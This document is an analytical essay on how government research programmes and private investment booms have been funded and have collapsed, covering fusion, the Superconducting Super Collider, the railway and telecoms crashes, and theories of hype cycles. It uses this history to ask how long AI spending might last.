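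How officials classified the work also mattered. President Reagan's first budget reduced the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million, because his administration thought companies should pay for such development. The same budget raised the request for fusion, which the administration treated as basic research, from $396 million to $460 million. The administration did not sharply reduce its fusion requests until fiscal 1986 and 1987.

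Statements of support are a poor guide to how long a government will keep funding a programme. Congress kept praising fusion research while cutting its budget. Committees described fusion's long-term promise in much the same language from the early 1960s to the 1980s. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000, but it did not provide the money to meet that goal.

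In fiscal 1996 Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third and told the programme to concentrate on science. Two years later it ordered the Department of Energy to leave ITER, an international project to build a much larger reactor, partly because the partners kept delaying a decision on construction. Congress seemed content with the smaller programme. Rowberg points out that the programme could not reach its goal on that budget because the next machines would cost far more, and that asking for them could lose the support it had regained. Developers of frontier AI may face a similar difficulty if each advance requires a much larger investment than the last.

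### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was designed to collide protons in an 87-kilometre ring in Texas, at nearly three times the energy of CERN's later Large Hadron Collider. Riordan (2016) writes in *A bridge too far*, a history of the project, that the Reagan administration launched it to restore American leadership in particle physics.

In 1987, backers of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) estimated its cost at $4.4 billion. A Congressional Budget Office report, *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), put this at $5.3 billion after including future inflation. The House of Representatives voted 331–92 in 1989 to start construction. That year a senior Department of Energy official promised to build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to *Looking Back* (1993), the American Institute of Physics' account of the cancellation.

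In late 1989 physicists learned that reducing the risks in the collider's design would cost roughly $2 billion more. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of a rival accelerator laboratory at Stanford, proposed lowering the collision energy from 40 to 35 trillion electronvolts to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else wanted the full energy, to be sure of finding the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s. Riordan adds that there was also a political reason to keep the full energy, because a weaker American collider would have given Congress reason to ask why physicists didn't simply join the European one.

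The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an internal estimate reached $11.8 billion in the autumn of 1990. The Department of Energy settled on an official figure of $8.25 billion in January 1991. Some of the apparent rise from $4.4 billion only reflected future inflation, but the official figure was still more than 50% above the $5.3 billion estimate.

Congress then provided only $517 million for fiscal 1993, when the project's backers needed about $700 million to keep it on schedule. In its next budget request, the Department of Energy expected reduced annual spending to delay the collider by three years and add $2 billion to its total cost. The delay and added cost made the project easier to attack.

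Foreign money could have reduced the cost of the Superconducting Super Collider to the US government, but little arrived. *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider*, a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found about $15 million in pledges and contributions by the end of fiscal 1992, against a goal of $1.7 billion. Another of the office's reports, *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule*, projected that construction and engineering services would cost $630 million more than the $1.25 billion planned.

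The House first voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in June 1992, by 232–181, but Senate supporters rescued it that year. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280–150, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Senate voted 57–42 in September to keep it. On 19 October the House voted 282–143 to make its negotiators insist on cancellation, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). The Senate's negotiators gave in two days later. Congress had spent about $2 billion by then, and it used the $640 million the administration had requested for the following year to close out contracts.

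In four years, the House went from supporting the collider by almost four to one to opposing it by two to one. AIP found few arguments that the science was unworthy. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, called it good science that the country could not afford. The House's membership had also changed. Of the 113 first-term members who took part in the key vote, 81 voted against the collider, and many of them had campaigned on cutting government spending. They had never promised to fund the project and saw it as a symbol of the budget deficit.

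### Cohen and Noll on why governments start and stop programmes

The standard economic case for public spending on technology is that companies spend less on research than would be best for society. A company that develops something new pays the full cost but captures only part of the benefit, because competitors copy it and customers gain from it. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) accepts this case but argues that political incentives prevent governments from acting on it well.

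They argue that elections make politicians want results they can claim within a few years, while research takes longer and often fails. Politicians therefore prefer large demonstration plants to small experiments, because a plant is visible and brings contracts and jobs to particular places. Officials commit to one design before researchers know enough to choose it. Early cost estimates tend to be too low, because the programme needs votes to begin.

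A small research programme has few local beneficiaries, so politicians can cancel it with little opposition. Once construction starts, contractors and workers lobby for continued funding, and legislators protect the spending in their districts even if the technology no longer makes economic sense. The programme ends when its coalition of supporters breaks up, perhaps because a new president has other priorities or because rising costs threaten other legislators' projects. Governments can therefore start programmes too readily, continue them too long and stop them for reasons unrelated to the technology's value.

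Congress kept funding the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee, one of the book's six case studies, until 1983, years after the economic case for it had weakened. Its estimated cost rose from about $700 million in the early 1970s to $4 billion in 1983. Meanwhile, growth in electricity demand slowed and uranium remained plentiful, which removed much of the reason for a reactor that made its own fuel. President Carter also opposed it because breeders produce plutonium, which countries can use in weapons.

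Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only one of the six projects, NASA's communications satellite programme, had benefits that outweighed its costs. NASA still decided to wind down that work in the early 1970s. A successful programme can create opponents, because companies that gain from the new technology take business from others.

Six cases are too few to condemn all public technology programmes. Research is risky, so a sensible funder should expect several failures for each success, and one large success could pay for them. The argument also fits commercial demonstrations better than Apollo, CERN or cancer research, which Congress and European governments did not expect to yield products that companies could sell at a profit. It best explains why a programme's survival is weak evidence of its value.

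### What separated the survivors from the casualties

International rivalry helped to start several programmes but did little to preserve them. Kennedy backed Apollo to beat the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration backed the Super Collider to overtake Europe. Fear of Japan similarly helped to bring public money back to AI in the 1980s. Apollo lost its urgency once the United States had won. Rivalry directly harmed the Super Collider, because foreign governments had little reason to contribute to a project meant to restore American leadership. Rowberg finds that foreign competition had stopped influencing Congress's decisions on fusion by the late 1960s, even though Japan and Europe later spent considerably more than the United States.

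Treaty commitments did far more to protect funding. CERN's Large Hadron Collider also went over budget. The 1996 estimate was 2.8 billion Swiss francs, and Riordan puts the cost by 2009 at over 4.3 billion. Member states dealt with the collider's problems in CERN's council, which usually works by consensus, so the project did not have to survive an annual vote in one parliament. Riordan considers this a large part of why CERN succeeded where the United States failed.

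Countries that sign a treaty can still stop paying. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983, but the laboratory could absorb the loss of one member. CERN also asked for less money. It put the new collider in an existing tunnel, used experienced staff and built slowly, whereas the Americans set up a new laboratory and needed a rapidly growing budget. Riordan thinks a smaller American collider at an existing laboratory would probably have survived. CERN's record makes this plausible, though it can't be tested.

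A project with cost and management problems can survive if it benefits people in many places. NASA's space station and the Super Collider both had such problems, but in the same week of June 1993 the House kept the station by a single vote and rejected the collider (AIP 1993). The station supported more jobs in more places. Cancer research has even broader support, because patients live in every district and universities across the country receive grants.

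Interim results protected programmes' funding when outsiders could use those results. Doctors could use new cancer treatments long before anyone had a general cure. Biologists could search for disease genes with partial maps of human DNA years before the Human Genome Project finished. Fusion researchers made great technical progress, but their machines consumed more power than they produced, so there was no electricity to sell. AI companies are in a better position than fusion researchers here because millions of people already use their models. But those users help sustain the spending only if they, or someone on their behalf, will pay enough.

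A fixed end point can protect a programme's budget until the deadline and then make the money easier to take away. Apollo had a clear goal, and NASA had little claim to the money once astronauts had landed on the Moon. The Human Genome Project also had a deadline and finished about two years early, but its American institute had taken on other work and kept its budget. Cancer research has no end point at which Congress could declare the work complete. An open-ended goal is not enough to protect funding, however. By 2000 the Department of Energy had no target date for commercial fusion power, and the fusion budget had shrunk anyway.

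These comparisons suggest that widely spread benefits and useful early results do more to keep a programme funded than a dramatic goal does. But the factors overlap. The Super Collider had few foreign partners, concentrated benefits and no usable results when Congress cancelled it, so it is impossible to tell how many of those weaknesses it could have overcome.

### How famous cases bias the sample

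People tend to remember programmes that achieved something spectacular or collapsed in public. A list of famous cases therefore misses many long-running programmes, such as weather satellites and agricultural research, which governments have funded for decades without much controversy. It also misses many small projects that officials quietly dropped after a year or two. These omissions bias estimates of how long funding lasts in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

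Even within the table, the estimate depends heavily on which programmes are counted. Five of the eight lost half their funding. Counting the years from each programme's peak until that loss, or until 2024 if it never happened, gives a total of about 120 years and a hazard rate of about 4% a year. Leaving out CERN raises the rate to about 7%. Counting only the five programmes that lost half their funding raises it to about 17%, because this excludes the years in which the other three kept theirs.

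The cases also aren't independent. Fusion, breeders and synthetic fuels all gained funding from the energy fears of the 1970s and lost funding when those fears faded, so they are closer to one observation than three. Seven of the eight programmes are American or largely American, and six depended mainly on annual decisions by Congress.

The answer also depends on whether we look at a single project or a whole field. The Super Collider lost all its funding, but American particle physics continued. NASA also outlasted Apollo, and its budget levelled off in the 1970s. A single large AI data centre could lose its funding as the collider did, while AI spending as a whole continued like that of NASA or cancer research.

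The table also measures from each programme's peak in funding, which people can identify only afterwards. Someone estimating fusion's future in 1977 would not have known that its funding was at its peak. AI spending is still growing, and these figures cannot show when it will peak, only roughly how quickly it might fall afterwards.

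## How did earlier private investment booms end?

Private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's railways in the 1840s and for most of the American telecoms networks built in the late 1990s. Both booms ended in heavy losses, and annual investment fell by about half or more within a few years of its peak. The number of people using the railways and networks kept growing.

### AI compared with earlier booms

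In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh compares projected US investment in AI data centres with earlier American booms, using average annual investment as a share of GDP. He circulated a first draft in March 2026 and a revised one in September for a Brookings Institution conference.

| Boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
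| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% (1956–1973) |
| Telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | Just over 1% |
| AI (projection) | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.6% (2025–2032) |

The September figures for railways and highways come from The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), and the one for telecoms comes from CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

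In March, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that announced and planned projects would add 200 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity. He estimated that a 0.2 GW campus costs about $8.2 billion, which put the total at $8.2 trillion. In September, he lowered the capacity completed by 2032 to 183 GW, still more than three times what is installed now. He also added spending on another 118 GW that would open later, which raised the total to $10.3 trillion. At his estimate of about $41 billion per GW, the 183 GW would cost about $7.5 trillion, so roughly a quarter of the projected spending is for data centres that would open after 2032.

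The table compares a forecast for AI with actual investment in railways and telecoms. The railway average includes the lean years after the financial panic of 1873, and the telecoms average includes the crash, but the AI average assumes that developers carry out their plans. A projection based on telecoms companies' plans in 1999 would also have been higher than the telecoms average in the table. The AI forecast also requires spending to rise much further. According to The Irish Times, whose figures are slightly higher than Wachter and Wachter's, the five hyperscalers spent $416 billion worldwide in 2025 and expect to spend $801 billion in 2026. That is equivalent to about 1.4% and 2.5% of US GDP. If those figures are a fair guide to the first two years, investment would have to average more than 4% of GDP over the next six.

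Averages are also lower than peak spending. Columbia Business School, summarising the March draft, describes the projected 2.8% as larger than the railway boom "at its peak", but the draft's 2.4% for railways is a 25-year average. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited in Bloomberg Opinion's *The AI Spending Boom Is Massive But Not Unprecedented*, put American railway investment in the late 1800s at 6% of GDP.

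Estimates of spending in a single boom can differ by a factor of two or more. Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* gives 0.4–0.7% of GDP a year for the interstate highways, and 1–2% for telecoms at its peak. Telecoms was only one part of the 1990s technology boom. According to Bloomberg Opinion, all US private investment in information-processing equipment and software reached 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000, slightly more than in the second quarter of 2025.

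The research firm TS Lombard, cited by Forbes Croatia, expects about $800 billion of AI spending worldwide in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States. Relative to the economy, AI is already one of the largest investment booms in American history, but it will be the largest only if most of the projected spending happens.

### The British railway mania

In the mid-1830s, British investors put about £70 million into new railway lines. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but construction continued, and by 1843–44 the investors were earning more than government bonds paid. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, calls this apparently the only gigantic investment mania that succeeded. He thinks it misled people in the next railway boom, because they had seen a crash that turned out to be premature.

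The second boom began in 1843–44, when interest rates were at a historical low. Investors could buy a £20 railway share with a deposit of perhaps £1 and pay the rest in instalments as the company built its line. *Democratising Speculation* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) reports that share prices more than doubled between 1843 and autumn 1845, by which time promoters had submitted 562 new schemes to Parliament. Many middle-class people were buying shares for the first time.

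Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so its approvals are a record of the boom. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives the mileage for each session:

| | 1843 | 1844 | 1845 | 1846 | 1847 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway approved | 91 | 805 | 2,700 | 4,538 | 1,354 | 8 |

British railway share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending did not peak until 1847, at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. GDP in those years was between £460 million and £600 million, so railway investment at its peak was 7–10% of GDP, about three times the share of US GDP that hyperscalers' capex is forecast to reach in 2026.

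Spending continued for years after the crash because companies had half-built lines. Shareholders no longer wanted to pay, but a finished line would earn at least a small return, while an abandoned one would earn nothing. In 1850 the companies were still investing more than in any year before 1845. Economic historians usually estimate that by the early 1850s annual investment had fallen by well over half from its peak.

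AI companies' share prices could likewise fall a year or two before construction does, because the companies have already signed contracts and leases for unfinished capacity. But their spending could fall sooner than construction, since chips make up much of the cost of a data centre and a company with a half-finished building can still buy fewer chips.

Railway shares reached their lowest level at the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York & North Midland Railway, which had originally cost £50 each, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Charles Darwin's main railway holding was down about 55% from its peak. Prices recovered somewhat, but in 1855 *The Economist*, while praising the railways as engineering, judged that "commercially, they are great failures".

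The railways cost more to build and run than investors had expected, and attracted less traffic. Odlyzko argues that for several years investors ignored reliable figures showing that demand would be too low. Other economists disagree. In econometric studies, they have found that railway share prices reflected dividends, growth and risk throughout, which suggests that investors were short-sighted but not irrational. If so, a careful investor in 1845 would have found the crash harder to foresee than Odlyzko thinks.

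Of the roughly 8,000 miles of railway that Parliament approved during the mania of the 1840s, companies had built about 4,000 by the early 1850s. The number of passenger journeys more than doubled between 1850 and 1860, but investment took longer to recover. Odlyzko describes another railway mania in the 1860s that was about as large as the first, though smaller relative to the economy. That mania also ended in a financial crisis, in 1866. The network kept expanding and reached its greatest length, about 20,000 miles, around 1920.

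### Repeated crashes in American railways

American railway building lasted for decades but did not grow steadily. Swedroe writes in *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand* that the network grew from about 30,000 miles of track in 1860 to 200,000 in 1900, financed mostly by bonds. Overbuilding contributed to the panics of 1873 and 1893. After the 1893 panic, a large share of the mileage went into receivership, meaning courts took control of companies that could not pay their debts.

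The annual construction figures in *Poor's Manual of the Railroads*, the industry's main yearbook, vary much more than the average share of GDP suggests. Companies built about 7,400 miles of railroad in 1871 and 1,700 in 1875. Construction rose to 11,600 miles in 1882, dropped to about 3,000 in 1885, and reached almost 13,000 in 1887. By the mid-1890s it was below 2,000 again.

Miles of new track are only a rough measure of investment, since companies also spent money on improving existing lines. But if a fall of 50% counts as a winter, American railway building had three in about 25 years. It passed its old peak after each of the first two, the second time within five years. If AI spending followed the same course, someone looking back from 2050 could still call it "sustained", even if some laboratories had run out of money during the troughs.

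### The telecoms crash

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone and data markets to more competition just as the public was discovering the internet. Companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. Equipment makers, including Lucent and Nortel, lent customers money to buy their products, much as Amazon and Google now invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Odlyzko estimates that the long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion.

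Many of the companies' plans overestimated how fast demand was growing. WorldCom's internet subsidiary claimed that traffic was doubling about every hundred days, or growing more than tenfold a year. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated in the late 1990s that it was doubling only about once a year. Engineers had also greatly increased the capacity of each cable by sending many colours of light down a single fibre. The networks therefore had far more capacity than anyone needed. By 2002 only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre was in use, and the price of sending data had collapsed.

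Telecoms shares lost roughly $2 trillion in the crash. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after its auditors discovered that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. WorldCom had more than $100 billion in assets, and its collapse was the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

According to the trade association USTelecom, American network companies spent about $118 billion on equipment and construction in 2000 and about half that in 2003. In 2022 they spent $102 billion, so they had still not matched the 2000 peak, even before adjusting for inflation.

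Internet traffic grew quickly the whole time. Companies could carry it on cables already in the ground, and they could often add capacity by replacing the electronics at each end. Heavy use of AI would therefore not guarantee heavy investment in data centres. If developers keep finding ways to answer more requests with each chip, they could serve many more customers without spending more on hardware. However, the telecoms companies had a large stock of idle fibre, whereas Anthropic says it has too little compute to meet demand.

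### How often new technologies produce bubbles

The railway and telecom booms are famous because they ended in crashes, so we cannot use them to estimate how often investment booms end that way. A better method is to list important technologies first and then count how many had a bubble.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. For 37 of them (73%), it found a bubble in the share prices of the companies that brought the innovation to market. Bubbles tended to be larger when an innovation was more radical, when it drew more public attention, and when its value depended on other products that worked with it. AI has all three characteristics.

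Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 88 technologies over about 150 years for their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), looking for speculative bubbles. They emphasise that many important technologies never had one. A bubble was more likely when nobody knew how a technology would make money, when investors could buy shares in companies that specialised in it, when many of those investors were inexperienced, and when the technology made a good story. Until recently, the public could invest in AI mostly by buying shares in large companies that also had other businesses. That is changing now that SpaceX has listed and Anthropic has filed to sell shares.

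A base rate of 73% is a reason to expect AI companies' share prices to fall sharply at some point, but it is not the probability that AI spending will fall by half. Both works define a bubble by what happened in financial markets, and investment can continue after share prices collapse, as it did in the British boom of the 1830s. The 73% also cannot be turned into a hazard rate, because counting bubbles per technology does not measure their timing. And because the sample includes only innovations that proved important, it is little help in estimating how often investors backed technologies that failed.

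### Semiconductors, the main counter-example

The semiconductor industry has kept increasing its research for about half a century. Since the 1970s, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates how many researchers the industry's research spending could employ, by dividing that spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep up the same rate of progress.

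Companies could pay for this because their sales grew too. Better chips made new products possible, from personal computers to smartphones, and revenue from each generation of chips helped pay for the next. Annual chip sales worldwide rose from $204 billion in 2000 to $336 billion in 2014, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Many investors hope AI will work the same way, with revenue from each model paying for a more expensive successor.

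Semiconductor research kept growing despite severe swings in the industry's investment. Semiconductor sales fell by almost a third in 2001. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment, a good measure of investment in factories, fell from $47.7 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2002, according to the trade association SEMI, and did not pass their old record until 2017. Revenue at Intel, then the largest chipmaker, fell by about a fifth in 2001, but the company spent $3.9 billion on research in 2000, $3.8 billion in 2001 and $4.0 billion in 2002.

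Even the best counter-example includes a fall in capital expenditure of more than half. It supports the narrower claim that research can survive such a fall if the companies doing it remain profitable, as Intel did throughout. An AI company that depends on investors to cover its losses would find it much harder to protect its research in a similar downturn.

The semiconductor industry is also exceptional. Economists study Moore's law because it lasted so long, and few technologies have improved so quickly for decades while finding new customers at every stage. The case shows that research effort can rise for five decades, but not how likely that is.

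### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

Some people who expect a crash still think the AI boom will be worthwhile. They argue that investors in a bubble pay for infrastructure that careful investors would not fund. The investors lose their money, but the infrastructure remains, and new owners can offer it cheaply to people who find good uses for it. The economist Carlota Perez built a theory of technological revolutions partly on this pattern.

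Railways and fibre both give some support to the argument that investment booms leave useful infrastructure behind. Odlyzko writes that it is easy to argue that the railway mania of the 1840s benefited the British economy as a whole by giving the country the world's best transport infrastructure. In the United States, online video and cloud computing later used fibre whose original owners had gone bankrupt.

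Quinn and Turner reject the argument for the railway mania, which they consider a deeply inefficient way to create a national network and too wasteful to be called useful. Their objection depends on comparing the mania with other ways to build a network. Britain was better off after the mania than it would have been with no new railways, but it could probably have built a better network for less money if promoters had not been competing to get their own schemes through Parliament.

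A more basic objection in AI's case is that most of the money goes on equipment that does not last. Well-maintained railway track and buried fibre can be useful for decades, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. He thinks chips are riskier security for loans than aircraft, which lenders have long accepted, because chips have shorter lives and their value depends on how AI models develop.

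The other third of the $10.3 trillion, about $3.4 trillion, is for buildings, substations and grid connections, which could last much longer. Power connections in particular might be valuable to other industries. But some of the buildings could also become outdated. A rack of servers in an older data centre typically used 5–10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can use well over 100 and often needs liquid cooling. Many data centres built before the boom cannot house such equipment without major alterations, and today's may have the same problem with later chips.

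Telecoms companies also spent heavily on electronics that soon became obsolete, so the contrast with earlier booms is a little less sharp than it looks. Software and research methods can also outlast the machines used to produce them. If spending on AI collapsed, the chips already installed would still work, and their owners would probably rent them out for any price above the cost of electricity and maintenance. AI researchers would then have cheap compute for a few years, until the chips needed replacing and someone had to decide whether to pay for new ones.

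## Why do attention and money come in waves?

Political scientists, sociologists and economists have tried to explain why enthusiasm for a cause or a technology builds up and then collapses. Their theories variously cover public attention, researchers' promises, private debt and government budgets. To help a forecaster, a theory has to identify a cause of the collapse that can be measured before the peak. Many of these theories let people recognise a peak only years later.

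### How the public loses interest

The economist Anthony Downs thought American public attention rarely stayed on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remained unsolved. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called the pattern the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages:

1. A problem is often at its worst before the public notices it, when only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
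2. A dramatic event alarms the public. People are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would take away something many of them enjoy.
4. Some people become discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage.
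5. Attention settles at a low level with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually survive.

Downs expected the cycle for problems that directly hurt only a minority (usually less than 15% of the population), that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting in themselves. AI fits this description only partly, because much of the attention it gets is excitement about products, and developers keep making news by releasing new systems. Concern about AI's harms could still follow the cycle, especially if people learn that preventing those harms means giving up tools they like.

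Downs based the cycle on his own observation and offered no statistics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it using 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as new agencies, replacements and closures. Reorganisation in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. They compared these peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade.

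Peters and Hogwood agreed with Downs that an issue keeps more attention after its peak than it had before. In areas that peaked early enough to compare, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. But the change varied widely between areas, and the last "decade" in their data covers twelve and a half years. Per year, the government reorganised welfare almost three times as often after the 1960s peak as in the 1950s, but transport slightly less often.

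These results support a weak version of Downs's theory, in which attention peaks and often leaves institutions behind. They don't show how long each stage lasts or that money follows attention. Peters and Hogwood chose not to use budgets as their measure because spending can change through inertia, without politicians taking new interest in the subject.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage of AI

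For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate each one for its relevance to AI, its optimism, and the hopes and fears it mentioned.

The share of the newspaper's articles discussing AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. This suggests that the newspaper was reporting the downturn more than causing it, which fits Schank's 1984 claim that the press was irrelevant. But the data start in 1986, too late to show whether coverage had begun to fall before the money did.

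Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI was small in the 1980s and more than three times as large in recent years. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of this fear over the whole period, but they saw a similar trend in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. Hope and fear therefore increased together as coverage grew, and rising concern alone was not a sign that interest was about to fall.

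Coverage then grew much faster. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that media attention rose about tenfold, based on 5,846 articles from the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A single newspaper may also miss what people read elsewhere. *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies* (Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele, 2016) finds that English-language print newspapers almost ignored a 2009 scientific paper linking the deaths of Chinese factory workers to nanoparticles, while online media covered it more. This is only one event, but it is a reason to be careful about using newspapers to measure public attention today.

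The coverage record includes only one fall and one recovery, more than twenty years apart, so it can't show how long a cycle usually lasts.

### Promises that become obligations

Researchers who want money for an unfinished technology have to tell funders what it will do. In the doctoral thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that such promises turn into requirements. Researchers announce an opportunity, and if colleagues and funders believe them, the technology gets a place on official agendas, along with money and staff. The researchers then have to deliver what they announced. Companies and governments also feel they must invest, because they expect their rivals to. One of Van Lente's cases was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

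This work helped found the sociology of expectations. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced the field in a special issue of a journal. Researchers in the field call expectations "performative", meaning that a description of the future leads people to act in the present, for instance by investing, and so helps bring that future about (Nerlich, 2017). Moore's law is the most successful example. Chipmakers expected their rivals to keep up with the trend, so they spent enough to keep up too.

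*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because nobody can yet demonstrate its value. It adds that failed expectations have badly damaged the reputations of some professions, institutions and industries. A larger promise therefore attracts more money now but makes disappointment more likely later. Large promises are hard to avoid because a researcher who promises less may lose the grant to a competitor who promises more. Moravec described the same pressure among the AI groups that DARPA funded in the 1970s.

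The theory predicts that funders will lose patience when researchers don't deliver what they promised on time. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, often of technologies already famous for hype, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and found that the hype followed a different pattern in each. Researchers can also replace an old promise with a new one before funders leave. Customers can already judge frontier AI products for themselves, but much of the investment still depends on what future models will do.

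### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known picture of these waves is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. In it, a new technology attracts publicity, and expectations rise to a peak faster than the technology improves. Early products disappoint buyers, so expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment". Suppliers then improve the products, buyers learn where they are useful, and adoption grows at a steadier pace. Every year, Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the final plateau.

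Few technologies have followed the curve. The investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies in Gartner's yearly emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. Over 50 appeared only once. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved through the stages in roughly the right order. Gartner sometimes renames technologies or drops them from the chart, so Mullany's count probably makes the curve look somewhat less accurate than it is.

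In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many others became widely used without a slump. About six in ten technologies that slumped never recovered, so there is little reason to assume that a technology in a slump will recover.

Gartner's ratings of AI have also been a poor guide to spending. Gartner put generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) at the peak of expectations in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. Many companies may well have been disappointed with their AI projects in 2025, but the hyperscalers increased their capital spending faster that year than the year before.

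### Minsky on debt

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of financial calm lead to crises. He divided borrowers into three types by how much of their debt payments their income could cover. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 7% interest to build a data centre and plans to repay it in equal yearly instalments over six years, about the useful life of the servers. It owes about $2.1 billion a year, of which $0.7 billion is interest in the first year.

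| Yearly income after running costs | Minsky's name for the borrower | How the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Hedge | It pays interest and repays the loan from its income |
| $1.5 billion | Speculative | It pays the interest, but has to borrow again to repay part of the loan |
| $0.5 billion | Ponzi | It has to borrow more or sell assets just to pay the interest |

After several years with few defaults, cautious lenders lose business to bolder ones. Borrowers take on more debt, and more of them need to refinance their loans. Higher interest rates or lower income can then turn a hedge borrower into a speculative one, or a speculative borrower into a Ponzi one. If lenders refuse to refinance, borrowers have to sell assets. Prices fall, which reduces the value of other borrowers' collateral and leads lenders to refuse more loans.

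Minsky's three categories are hard to measure across a whole economy, so economists have mostly tested a simpler version of the theory, in which rapid credit growth leads to crises. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found this pattern in 14 countries between 1870 and 2008. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen studied countries since the Second World War. When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither had.

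These were crises of whole financial systems, so the 40% does not apply to a fall in AI investment. More than half of these booms also did not end in a crisis within three years. But Minsky's theory is useful for distinguishing companies that borrow to invest from those that don't. A company that pays for data centres from its profits, or by selling shares, has no loan to refinance, so it can't be forced to sell in the way he described, even if it regrets the investment. The theory therefore becomes more relevant to AI as more of the build-out depends on debt.

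### Perez on technological revolutions

Minsky's theory applies to any asset. Carlota Perez, whose 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* set out the theory that bubbles pay for useful infrastructure, tried to explain why the largest bubbles form around new technologies. She identified five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century:

- mechanised industry and canals, from 1771
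- steam and railways, from 1829
- steel, electricity and heavy engineering, from 1875
- oil, cars and mass production, from 1908
- information and telecommunications, from 1971

Each technological revolution begins with an installation period, in which investors move money out of older industries with declining returns and into the new technology. Eventually they buy shares mainly because prices are rising, and a crash follows. Governments then change regulations and institutions. In the deployment period, established companies spread the technology through the economy and earn steadier profits. Investors cause the waves because they move faster than the institutions that would make the technology widely useful.

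The theory predicts one major crash roughly in the middle of each revolution. In Perez's chronology, it came 18 to 30 years after the start. But five cases are a small sample, and Perez chose the starting dates knowing how events had turned out. The fifth revolution also had two major crashes, in 2000 and 2008. Perez later explained these as two parts of one turning point, but a theory is difficult to refute if it allows crashes eight years apart to count as a single turning point.

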